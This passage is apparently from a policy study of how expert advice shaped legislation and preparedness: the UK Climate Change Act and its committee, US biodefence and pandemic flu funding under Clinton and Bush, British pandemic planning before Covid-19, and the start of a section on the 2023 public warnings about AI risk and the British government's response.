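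In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, weakened some net zero policies and argued that Parliament should see the plans for meeting a carbon budget before voting on it. His government also delayed appointing a permanent chair of the committee, and LSE warned that this would make it harder for the committee to prepare its advice on the next budget.

Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, examined parliamentary discussions of net zero between March 2023 and March 2025. Most speakers still treated the committee as an authority, but government members mostly cited it to defend fossil fuel investment and policy reversals, while opposition members cited it to demand more action. For 2008–2018, by contrast, the researchers had found little sign of governments using the committee to justify themselves. They also conclude that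 governments sometimes misrepresent the committee's findings. A related project by Averchenkova and Machani (2026) uses more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions from 2019 to 2025 to study the effects of Brexit, Covid-19, the cost of living and growing polarisation.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. She called it "Labour's law", although Cameron had campaigned for it. May called the pledge a "retrograde step". In *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, Ward (2025) disputed her account of the law. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading the opinion polls, had already promised to abandon net zero.

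Repealing the Climate Change Act would require a new Act of Parliament. Estelle Dehon, a barrister who specialises in climate law, told Carbon Brief that repealing it without putting similar commitments in its place would breach Britain's treaty obligations. Such a breach might lead to lawsuits and trade disputes, but a government with a secure majority could still repeal the Act.

In February 2025 the committee advised that the Seventh Carbon Budget, for 2038–2042, should require an 87 per cent cut in emissions by 2040. Friends of the Earth lobbied again, and its briefing for MPs listed Mike Childs as the contact. The Commons passed the budget by a comfortable majority in June 2026. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder 2026, *'A decisive moment'*).

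The same month, the committee's annual progress report found that the government was cutting emissions too slowly and needed a more ambitious plan for electrification. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) shows that the committee based much of its case on lower energy bills and energy security, arguments that may appeal to politicians who care less about the climate. Ministers may nevertheless weaken the targets for electric car sales. MPs preparing to question the committee in September listed this possibility among their topics, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).

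### Whether the committee has too much power

Critics say that the committee has become a campaigner and lets politicians avoid responsibility for expensive decisions. Victoria Hewson made this case most fully for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. She argues that climate policy moves costs between generations and between households, and that only elected politicians should make such choices. The committee's advisory status is meant to protect that principle, but she thinks it does little if everyone expects ministers to follow the advice. She also objects to the committee's media work, including its stated aims of informing a "national conversation" and countering misinformation. The Institute's *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) quotes a stronger complaint from a colleague of Hewson's, that the committee was "acting like an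 eco-activist NGO" by commenting on diets and foreign aid.

Hewson's best evidence concerns the net zero target. The committee estimated in 2019 that reaching it would cost 1–2 per cent of GDP a year. Parliament approved the target with little debate, and it became law long before the committee published the underlying calculations. The committee resisted requests for them, arguing partly that they would confuse the public. A tribunal eventually ordered their release and found that nobody outside the committee's team of analysts had examined the spreadsheets. The committee has since lowered its estimate to about 0.2 per cent of GDP, so the original figure may have been too high, but MPs should have been able to check it before they voted.

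The claim that the committee dictates policy is much weaker. Ministers accepted fewer than a quarter of its recommendations, and they control its budget and appointments. Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister who chaired it from 2012 to 2023, told Dudley that he had been "very tough" about stopping it from expanding its role. The Act also requires the committee to consider involving the public, which supports at least some of its media work. The Conservatives' complaint is awkward because Cameron originally wanted the committee to have more power than it got.

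Some climate scientists make the opposite criticism. Kevin Anderson of the University of Manchester, quoted in the Morning Star, said in 2024 that the committee could push hard "within dominant political norms" but not beyond them, because the government had set it up and paid for it. The delay in appointing a chair shows one way ministers can put pressure on the committee without changing the law.

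Democratic control is therefore strong over policies and weaker over targets, where for years MPs largely accepted the committee's figures with little scrutiny. Publishing the calculations before each vote would answer the most serious part of the criticism without ending the committee's independence. Ed Miliband promised an assessment of costs and benefits before the vote on the seventh budget, but said the delivery plan would come later.

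### The Act under the four tests

Britain was not in a climate emergency when Parliament passed the Act. A new Conservative leader, a well-organised campaign and growing public concern opened the policy window. Extreme weather matters more for the committee's detailed advice. Dudley found that officials sometimes acted on recommendations during or after such events.

The Act is also binding, as the High Court's two rulings confirm. The committee's recommendations on how to meet the targets are not.

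The Act counts as durable because officials are still carrying it out after 18 years, despite changes of government in 2010 and 2024. But both incoming governments supported it, and Cameron had helped to bring it about. No government has yet come to power promising to repeal it.

Good evidence links the Act's contents to expert advice. Worthington's carbon budgets appear in the final law, and the 80 per cent target followed the shadow committee's recommendation within weeks. But the decision to legislate at all owes more to campaigners and to competition between the parties. Scientists had recommended deep cuts since 2000, but ministers agreed to make them legally binding only after Cameron and the Liberal Democrats had endorsed the Big Ask.

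## Two American presidents, two books and the plans for biological threats, 1998–2006

Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each asked Congress for money to prepare for a possible biological disaster, and each told reporters that a book had influenced him. Clinton had read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack on New York, and Bush had read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 flu pandemic. Few media figures reach a head of government so directly, but in both cases officials and scientists were already working on the same danger.

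### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Preston had already written *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction bestseller about Ebola. His novel was on sale by December 1997, when Salon (1997) reported that experts found its scenario highly realistic, although reviewers disagreed about its merits as fiction.

On 10 April 1998 Clinton met scientists and officials at the White House. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998), the record of a signed photograph, lists the geneticists Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter and the health secretary, Donna Shalala, among those present. The defense secretary, William Cohen, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, attended part of the meeting.

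Six weeks later, in a speech at the Naval Academy in Annapolis, Clinton promised a national strategy against biological attack. The White House's *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998) set out four aims: identify an outbreak quickly, train and equip emergency workers, stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians, and use genetic engineering to develop better ones. On 8 June Clinton asked Congress for an extra $294 million. According to the White House's *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism* (1998), $190 million was for equipment, training and planning, $94 million for the stockpile and disease surveillance, and $10 million for research.

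The following January, Clinton said in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999) that Congress had increased the budget for chemical and biological preparedness by 39 per cent. That figure is his own and covers a wider budget than the $294 million, so it does not show how much of that sum he received. He then asked for nearly $1.4 billion for the next year, more than double what the government had spent two years earlier.

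### Whether the novel mattered

MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the new policy an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. The day before Clinton's January speech, two *New York Times* reporters asked him how he had become interested in the subject. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (Clinton, 1999), he first talked about terrorist attacks in New York, Tokyo and Oklahoma City, and about the weapons scientists whom the Soviet Union had left behind. He then mentioned *The Cobra Event*, adding that Preston's sources had seemed "fairly credible" to him. He also said that he had been raising the issue for six years. Presidents have an interest in appearing farsighted, so his account needs checking against the dates.

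The dates mostly support him. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher, suggests that Clinton's orders on terrorism from 1994 onwards, including a 1996 directive, were "perhaps" based on his reading of Preston's novel and another book. But the novel did not exist when he issued the first of them. By May 1998 military experts were training emergency workers for the country's 120 largest cities, and the Pentagon had added $1 billion to its five-year plan for chemical and biological defence.

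The Soviet defector Ken Alibek was another influence. He had been second in command of the Soviet Union's main biological weapons organisation before moving to the United States in 1992, and he began to speak publicly about the organisation in February 1998. Preston published a long profile of him in the *New Yorker* in March. Alibek's revelations therefore reached Washington within a few months of Preston's own warning, and partly through Preston.

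The civilian stockpile was the main new element in 1998. Earlier programmes had concentrated on soldiers and emergency workers, and the White House described the stockpile as the first of its kind. It appeared in the plan within six weeks of the roundtable, so the scientists probably influenced it more than the novel did. The novel may still have made Clinton more eager to meet them.

### Lederberg's role

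Lederberg had won a Nobel Prize at 33 and had advised the Pentagon through its Defense Science Board since 1979. Clinton joked in his January speech that Lederberg's panel had given him experts to cite, so that "nobody thought I was just reading too many novels late at night". The scientists made it easier for Clinton to act on a fear that his staff might otherwise have dismissed.

Other scientists disagreed with Lederberg about the remedy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Richard Nixon's administration to give up biological weapons in 1969, thought strong international agreements would do more good than military defences. Both men considered the danger real but worried that the Clinton administration was overstating it. In November 1997 Cohen had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate a city. Lederberg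 criticised the performance and warned that such exaggeration might encourage terrorists to acquire biological weapons.

Other advocates thought Cohen's demonstration with the sugar worked. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) interviewed experts who had tried to alert politicians to bioterrorism, and one called the demonstration "transformative". Another used to carry a bottle of harmless white powder to his talks to show how easily someone could take anthrax through security. The interviewees advised giving politicians a short list of facts and relating them to the politicians' own districts. They also recommended a method one called "hurt 'em and heal 'em", which meant always following the frightening part with something the politicians could do.

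### Dark Winter and the anthrax letters

D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. Until then doctors had mostly left bioterrorism to the military, intelligence agencies and the police. The centre convened a working group to recommend medical defences against the most likely biological agents, and it organised exercises for officials.

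The best known of these exercises was Dark Winter, which the centre ran with other institutes at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001. Former officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, during a simulated smallpox attack that began in three states. The players received news reports and briefings, and had to decide who should get the limited vaccine and whether to restrict travel. The disease spread faster than they could contain it, and the vaccine ran out.

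Schoch-Spana and colleagues report that the people who ran such exercises considered them particularly influential in raising awareness. However, the researchers work at the same Johns Hopkins centre, since renamed, and their interviewees were judging their own efforts. The interviews also contain good evidence that the exercises had limited effect. One expert had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but members of Congress began calling him the day after.

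That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to two senators and several news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others. One interviewee thought the letters had done more than his own campaigning to raise awareness and get people to act.

The government's smallpox vaccine orders show why it is hard to give Dark Winter much credit. The government had agreed in 2000, before the exercise, to spend $343 million on a new supply. It ordered enough for every American after the exercise, but the anthrax letters had come in between. The exercise may still have helped officials see why they needed more.

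### Bush and *The Great Influenza*

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in 1997 in Hong Kong, where it killed six. *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister, 2005), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported more than 120 human cases and 60 deaths by November 2005. Nearly all the victims had caught it from birds, but scientists feared that it would begin to spread easily between people.

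Bush read Barry's book that summer at his ranch in Texas. Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, an ABC News report from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, relies largely on the memories of two former aides. Fran Townsend, then his homeland security adviser, recalled that Bush gave her the book and told her, "We need a national strategy." She was sceptical, and busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires. Bush replied that a pandemic might not happen during his presidency but that the country needed a plan. According to the report, he had an advance copy, which is odd because the book had been on sale since early 2004.

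At a news conference on 4 October 2005, Bush said that he had read the book to get "a better handle on what the decisionmaking process would be" (Bush 2005, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He went on to discuss whether to quarantine part of the country and whether soldiers should enforce the quarantine. The Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* reported that the book had heightened his concern, which goes further than his words in the transcript.

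He announced the strategy on 1 November at the National Institutes of Health and asked for $7.1 billion. The largest item in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) was $2.8 billion for growing vaccine in cell cultures, which would be faster to expand than the usual production in hens' eggs. About $1.5 billion was for buying vaccine and $1 billion for antiviral drugs, but only $251 million was for detecting and containing outbreaks abroad.

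### Why the request grew so quickly

Officials had begun preparing for a flu pandemic before the president read the book. A chronology in the U.S. Senate's *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2006), the record of a hearing on 2 November 2005, lists several years of work on H5N1. Government scientists had made a vaccine and were testing it, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had spent a year writing guidance that became part of the new national health plan. The government had also bought about 5.5 million courses of the antiviral Tamiflu. The White House already had a biodefence directorate, and one of its officials explained the strategy to reporters in *Press Briefing on the Avian Flu by Dr. Rajeev Venkayya* (Venkayya, 2005).

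The sums, however, had been small:

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| January 2004 | Congress funds development of pandemic vaccines | $50 million |
| December 2004 | Congress funds a second year | $99 million |
| 15 July 2005 | Administration asks for vaccine and drugs for 20 million people | $150 million |
| Late October 2005 | Senate adds pandemic money to a spending bill | $7.975 billion |
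| 1 November 2005 | Bush asks for funds for the national strategy | $7.1 billion |
| December 2005 | Congress approves a first instalment | $3.8 billion |
| June 2006 | Congress approves a second instalment | $2.3 billion |

Mike Leavitt, the health secretary, gave the senators a scientific reason for the jump between July and November. Trials had shown that the H5N1 vaccine worked, but only with two doses, each six times as strong as a normal flu jab. The country had one licensed manufacturer of egg-based flu vaccine, which could supply only a small fraction of the population. Leavitt wanted enough vaccine for 300 million people within six months of an outbreak, and most of the $6.7 billion he requested for his department was for vaccines. His explanation is more specific than anything in the stories about the book, and he gave it at the time.

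A week before Bush announced his plan, the Senate had voted to add nearly $8 billion, which is further evidence that the money did not depend on his reading. Tom Harkin, one of the sponsors, said he was not surprised that the Senate's plan and Bush's were so similar, because "we're all talking to the same people". He named the health secretary, the CDC, the National Institutes of Health and the drug companies. H5N1 was alarming other governments too, and Britain was planning for a flu pandemic.

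Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005, and the government's slow response damaged Bush badly, which made preparedness politically valuable. At the October news conference, a reporter asked whether Katrina was one reason for his interest in using the military during a pandemic, and he began his answer with "Yes". Time observed that he had seemed eager to show how much he had studied the flu while critics were attacking him over the hurricane.

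Barry's book probably mattered most inside the White House, where Townsend and others had doubted that a pandemic plan deserved their time. Vaccine money was likely in any case, but a strategy that involved the whole government, including the military, needed the president's attention. Senators also invited Barry to testify straight after Leavitt and his scientists. He told them that officials in 1918 had destroyed public trust with false reassurances, and he urged them to rehearse their plans. He cited his home city, New Orleans, which had evacuated badly before a hurricane in 2004, corrected its mistakes and done much better before Katrina.

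### How warnings failed to reach Congress

The 2005 hearing also shows a weakness in the formal channel. Requests and testimony from federal agencies had to pass through the White House budget office, which could tone them down. "We need some whistleblowers, starting with the Secretary," said Arlen Specter, who chaired the hearing. He suspected that government scientists had known much more about the flu threat than they had told his subcommittee.

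Specter gave the example of the CDC's laboratories. He had heard rumours that they were in a terrible state, but nobody in the administration had told him so. While near Atlanta for a wedding in April 2000, he visited the CDC and found leading scientists working in hallways. Congress began paying for new buildings that year. Books and newspapers don't need clearance from the budget office. At another U.S. Senate hearing, on epidemics and bioterrorism, the presiding senator said *The Hot Zone* had got him thinking about the subject.

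### What Congress paid for

The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) puts the emergency money for the 2006 financial year at $6.1 billion, about 86 per cent of Bush's request. The first part was $3.8 billion. A later U.S. Senate hearing gives it as $3.3 billion, apparently counting only the health department's share. When Congress approved the remaining $2.3 billion, Leavitt called it "a second installment in response to the President's requests", according to CIDRAP's *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness*.

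The administration set aside $100 million to help states and cities write and test their plans, much less than the vaccine programme got. It expected states to pay about 75 per cent of the cost of 31 million courses of antiviral drugs, and Harkin objected that poorer states might go without. He also found nothing in the plan about how hospitals would cope with a rush of patients.

Meanwhile the administration proposed cutting ordinary public health budgets. Specter said its regular request for the CDC was $475 million lower than the year before, and Senator Patty Murray said it had reduced funding for state and local health departments by $130 million. The pandemic money was a one-off emergency payment, and the cuts affected the staff who would have to use what it bought.

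### The 2006 law and BARDA

The stockpile Clinton started became the Strategic National Stockpile, and the Bush administration used it to buy flu drugs and H5N1 vaccine. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed two laws that made biodefence more permanent. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 promised drug companies a government buyer for treatments against biological weapons. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006 created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA).

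BARDA, an agency in the health department, pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through the last and most expensive stages of development. Companies seldom pay for this themselves because governments are almost the only buyers for products such as smallpox treatments. Clinton told the National Academy in 1999 that there was no market for such products and the government had to fund them. In 2020 BARDA financed several Covid-19 vaccines.

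Some public health specialists opposed the whole approach. According to Schoch-Spana and colleagues, their main objection was that spending on anthrax and smallpox took money from diseases that already killed large numbers of people, such as tuberculosis and malaria. Some biologists similarly complained that it took money from basic research. This criticism applied less to the flu plan because new vaccine factories would also help against seasonal flu, which the CDC then estimated killed 36,000 Americans in a normal year.

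### Alarm and neglect

Interest in the 2005 strategy faded after about three years. Good Morning America reports that officials never completed large parts of it and shelved others. Tom Bossert, who worked in the Bush White House and later advised Donald Trump on homeland security, said it had become harder each year to justify the money and staff. He thought preparedness needed a yearly budget, institutions that could outlast a president, and experienced leaders.

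Congress tended to provide money after an outbreak had begun. It approved more than $7 billion for the swine flu pandemic in 2009, about $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Strategic National Stockpile gave out tens of millions of masks in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

Pandemic offices in the White House have been equally unstable. Barack Obama's administration set one up in the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic, and Trump's dissolved it in 2018. Joe Biden restored it, and in 2022 Congress created a separate office by law, which should have made it harder to abolish. In 2025, during Trump's second term, that office still existed but had almost no staff. That August, the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

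### The biodefence and flu plans under the four tests

Both presidents acted before an emergency. By 1998, three years had passed since the Tokyo attack, which took place abroad and involved a chemical. In 2005, H5N1 was spreading among birds, but the White House said there was no pandemic. The 2006 law also meets the first test, although Congress would probably have been less interested without the anthrax letters.

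Clinton's stockpile and Bush's vaccine programme both had funding, and the 2006 law was binding. The 2005 national strategy was only a document, so only the parts that Congress funded count as policy.

The stockpile has lasted through five changes of president, and BARDA through four changes of party in the White House. Both are durable, but much of the rest of the 2005 strategy fails this third test.

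On the fourth test, the April 1998 roundtable plausibly led to the stockpile, but the evidence is mainly the order of events and Clinton's thanks to Lederberg. The evidence of a link is stronger for 2005, because Leavitt told Congress which trial results had led him to ask for more. The evidence that the books had an influence comes almost entirely from the presidents and their aides, and Bush said only that Barry's book had helped him understand the decisions he might face.

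## Britain's expert committees and pandemic planning before Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. It had a national risk assessment that ranked pandemic influenza first, a written strategy, several standing committees of specialists and a chief scientific adviser in most government departments. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the inquiry's first report, drew on more than 200 witness statements and about 18,000 documents. The evidence of what advisers told the government is unusually good because the inquiry could compel officials to produce their papers.

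### The national risk assessment

From 2005 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified National Risk Assessment of emergencies that might happen within five years. From 2008 it also released a public version. Pandemic influenza was the highest risk in the assessment. One official briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century.

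For each type of risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a severe but plausible version of the event. They had two for infectious disease:

| Assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: non-fatal cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

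The figures for other diseases came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the Department of Health, judged an outbreak of that size "likely" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials still used the SARS figures as their worst case, and so planned as if an outbreak of any new disease other than flu would stay small.

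Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already warned that people might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for many different pandemics. The assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but never received one that covered the whole country, and it doubts that one existed.

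### The committees and chief advisers

Hallett lists nine expert groups with a role in infectious disease. One was the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG). Others covered vaccines, dangerous pathogens, infections that pass from animals to people, and mathematical modelling. Most worked for the health department and reported to its officials. The departmental chief scientific advisers usually met weekly with the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised the prime minister and Cabinet. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer from October 2019, called the system complex and imperfect but one of the stronger ones internationally.

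Some of the groups had narrow remits. The modelling committee was called the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling until 2022, when "Infections" replaced "Influenza" in its name. The two overlapping boards of officials responsible for pandemic preparations also dealt only with flu. Unlike the Climate Change Committee, the disease committees did not report to Parliament every year on the government's progress.

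Some senior advisers raised matters that nobody had asked about. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to David Cameron, the prime minister, to recommend approving the latest risk assessment, but noted that officials used it only "variably" when deciding how to prevent emergencies or reduce their effects. He made the same point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014 and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, who then held the post, warned Hammond that the assessment did not show well enough how one risk could set off others. She agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began within months.

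### The 2011 influenza strategy

The Department of Health published its pandemic strategy in November 2011, after Hine's review. Planners assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of them would die. With Britain's 2020 population, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. The stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths over as little as 15 weeks.

The strategy treated stopping a new virus as almost certainly impossible. It relied mainly on hygiene advice, medicines and voluntary cooperation, with the government encouraging healthy people to carry on with their normal lives. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that this was a "flawed doctrine" and a worse mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a document he inherited, although he had been in charge of it for 18 months before the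 pandemic. Whitty "half" agreed. He thought planners had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

Officials believed they could adapt the strategy to other diseases, a view they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Sally Davies, chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic. NHS England had a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections that routinely used contact tracing and isolation, but nobody planned to expand those methods for a pandemic.

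The plan also lacked a clear owner. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for it, and none updated it. The Cabinet Office wrote the risk assessments, while the health department led on pandemics. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said the Treasury planned only for financial and economic emergencies, so no department had worked out how to support the economy during a long outbreak.

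### Exercise Cygnus

The government tested its flu plans in Exercise Cygnus on 18–20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, including staff from health departments, other ministries and the NHS, and local emergency planners from across the country, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). SAGE, the scientific group that advises ministers during emergencies, also participated, according to an official note in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Exercise Cygnus*.

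The scenario opened in the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic, close to its peak. In it, up to half the population would catch the virus and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die. Because the scenario started so late, participants could practise coping with mass illness but not preventing it.

The evaluators found that Britain's command structures were a sound basis for a response but judged its plans, policies and capability insufficient for a severe pandemic, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The London Economic, reporting on a copy leaked to the *Guardian* in 2020, noted that local organisations lacked joint plans and that evaluators doubted whether social care could provide the expected support. The government published the full report later that year as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). Outside experts had therefore been unable for nearly four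 years to read the findings or ask what ministers were doing about them.

The report made 22 recommendations. One was for seven departments to work out together how to manage a large number of extra deaths, and another was for better plans for prisons, as Public Health England set out. Officials later checked progress on all 22, and their document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that only eight were complete by June 2020. DHSC's *Annex A*, a statement by the health department, says that the government accepted every recommendation and that its plans had "taken forward" actions on all of them, which could be true even though most were unfinished.

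The delay had two main causes. In February 2017 a ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards commissioned a programme of work based partly on the lessons of Cygnus. The sub-committee never met again, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019. Cameron and Oliver Letwin, the minister who had run it for him, told the inquiry that such a committee was necessary because it put the prime minister's authority behind preparations. From 2018 the government also moved emergency planners to work on a possible no-deal Brexit, and much of the pandemic work stopped. Hancock argued that the Brexit preparations had some benefit because officials learned more about the supply of medicines.

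### Too little challenge

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She blamed ministers for not questioning the advice they received, and the advisory system for not giving them a wide enough range of scientific opinion and policy options. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and "groupthink" often weakened their advice.

The risk assessment is the clearest example of a lack of outside scrutiny. Officials had been producing it for about 15 years before they commissioned the first external review, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, in January 2021. The Academy recommended that officials consider several scenarios for each risk and put less emphasis on likelihood, which is often hard to estimate. Letwin, Walport and Vallance agreed that the focus on likelihood had been a mistake. The 2022 assessment included broader disease scenarios.

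There is less direct evidence about dissent inside the committees. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, pointed out that nobody outside knows how much the members disagreed in meetings. The scientist also thought it unrealistic to expect ministers without scientific training to ask the right questions.

### The proposed statutory body

Hallett's ten recommendations include a Cabinet-level committee on civil emergencies in each of the four governments, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans. The recommendation she called "most important" was for a new independent body created by law, according to Markson (2025) in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

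The body would advise all four governments, assess how well prepared the country was and recommend what skills and equipment it needed. It would also consult charities and local public health directors about protecting vulnerable people. Because legislation takes time, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended setting up an interim version within 12 months, by July 2025, according to its *About this module*.

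The government replied in January 2025. It admitted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been (UK Government (2025)) and broadly accepted the report, but it did not commit to the new body. Twycross (2025), speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said ministers agreed with independent scrutiny in principle but wanted time to choose a method that would fit existing arrangements and have support in all four nations.

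Hallett wrote again in March 2025 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*). The minister responsible, McFadden (2025), replied that a review of national resilience would explain how the government planned to bring in more independent scrutiny. The government published its Resilience Action Plan that July. In March 2026, responding to the inquiry's second report, the government cited this plan and changes to its crisis structures as progress since the first report.

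Ministers now report on the recommendations through an online dashboard, which the Cabinet Office last updated on 27 November 2026 (Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025)). Bereaved families have also set up a tracker. They say they never saw the inquiry as the end goal and want to know whether the inquiry leads to change (Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026)).

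### Why the advice was not enough

Competition for money and attention best explains the unfinished work on flu. Ministers accepted the lessons of Cygnus but then gave priority to Brexit. Hallett acknowledges that only elected politicians can decide how much to spend preparing for an event that may never happen, and that they will be tempted to put more immediate problems first.

Narrow remits explain why Britain had no plan for a coronavirus pandemic better than the failure to complete all 22 recommendations does. Officials used two disease categories, and a new virus that spread like flu but was not flu fitted neither. Apparently no committee had the job of checking whether the categories made sense. If officials had completed every recommendation, the extra hospital and social care capacity would have helped in any pandemic, but the plans would still have been for flu.

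The advisers also bear some responsibility. Experts throughout the Western world had good reason to tell governments that flu was the greatest threat. Flu caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Hallett still considers it the biggest predictable danger. But SARS had shown that a coronavirus could spread between countries, and in 2015 a single traveller with the related disease MERS started a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals. Several departments told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but Hallett rejected that defence. She had hindsight, but she criticises planners for ignoring a whole class of pandemic, which they could have considered without predicting Covid-19.

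Flu planning had some value. Public Health England managed stockpiles for a flu pandemic, and officials had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill that gave them a starting point for emergency legislation in 2020. The health department says its flu plans informed the response to Covid-19. Hallett praised the strategy's aims, which included protecting society and the economy as well as health, but found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy at its first real test.

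A body that could choose its own questions might have noticed the gap between the two disease categories. But Walport had that freedom and wrote directly to the prime minister, with little effect. His letter was private, so nobody outside government could press for an answer. A statutory body would need to publish its advice and have a right to a reply. The Climate Change Committee publishes its advice and has a right to a reply, but ministers still turn down most of its detailed recommendations.

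### Pandemic planning under the four tests

Britain's pandemic planning passes the first test because it took place outside an emergency. The risk assessment began in 2005, and the 2011 strategy came out more than a year after the swine flu pandemic ended, although that pandemic had prompted the review behind the strategy.

The second test gives a mixed result. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 placed binding duties on local emergency services and councils, and the flu stockpiles had funding. But the strategy was only a policy document, and ministers could accept the Cygnus recommendations without providing the money or staff to carry them out.

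The strategy does not count as durable, although it remained in force for more than eight years under three prime ministers. Officials had stopped much of the work it required before the pandemic, and the government dropped it when the pandemic arrived. The risk assessment has lasted longer and is still used in revised form.

On the fourth test, the documents clearly link the plans to expert advice. Hine's review led to the strategy, and the 2013 advice on dangerous pathogens was the basis for the small-outbreak scenario.

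## Public warnings about AI and the British government, 2023–2026

In spring 2023 AI researchers and company heads began warning publicly that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, and some raised the possibility of human extinction. By November the British government had hosted an international summit on the danger and founded an institute to test new models. The institute has now worked under three prime ministers. In 2024 Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI systems, but by the start of December 2026 the government had not introduced one.

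### The warnings of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk signed it. No major laboratory paused. A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply a set of general principles.

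Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born scientist whose research underlies most current AI, told the *New York Times* at the start of May that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American NGO, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

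### Who persuaded Rishi Sunak

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out. Their joint account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. *Time* later reported, citing two people who knew about the meeting, that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed the statement. If so, he knew about the statement before its release. *Time* also reported that the three agreed to let British officials test their models before launch.

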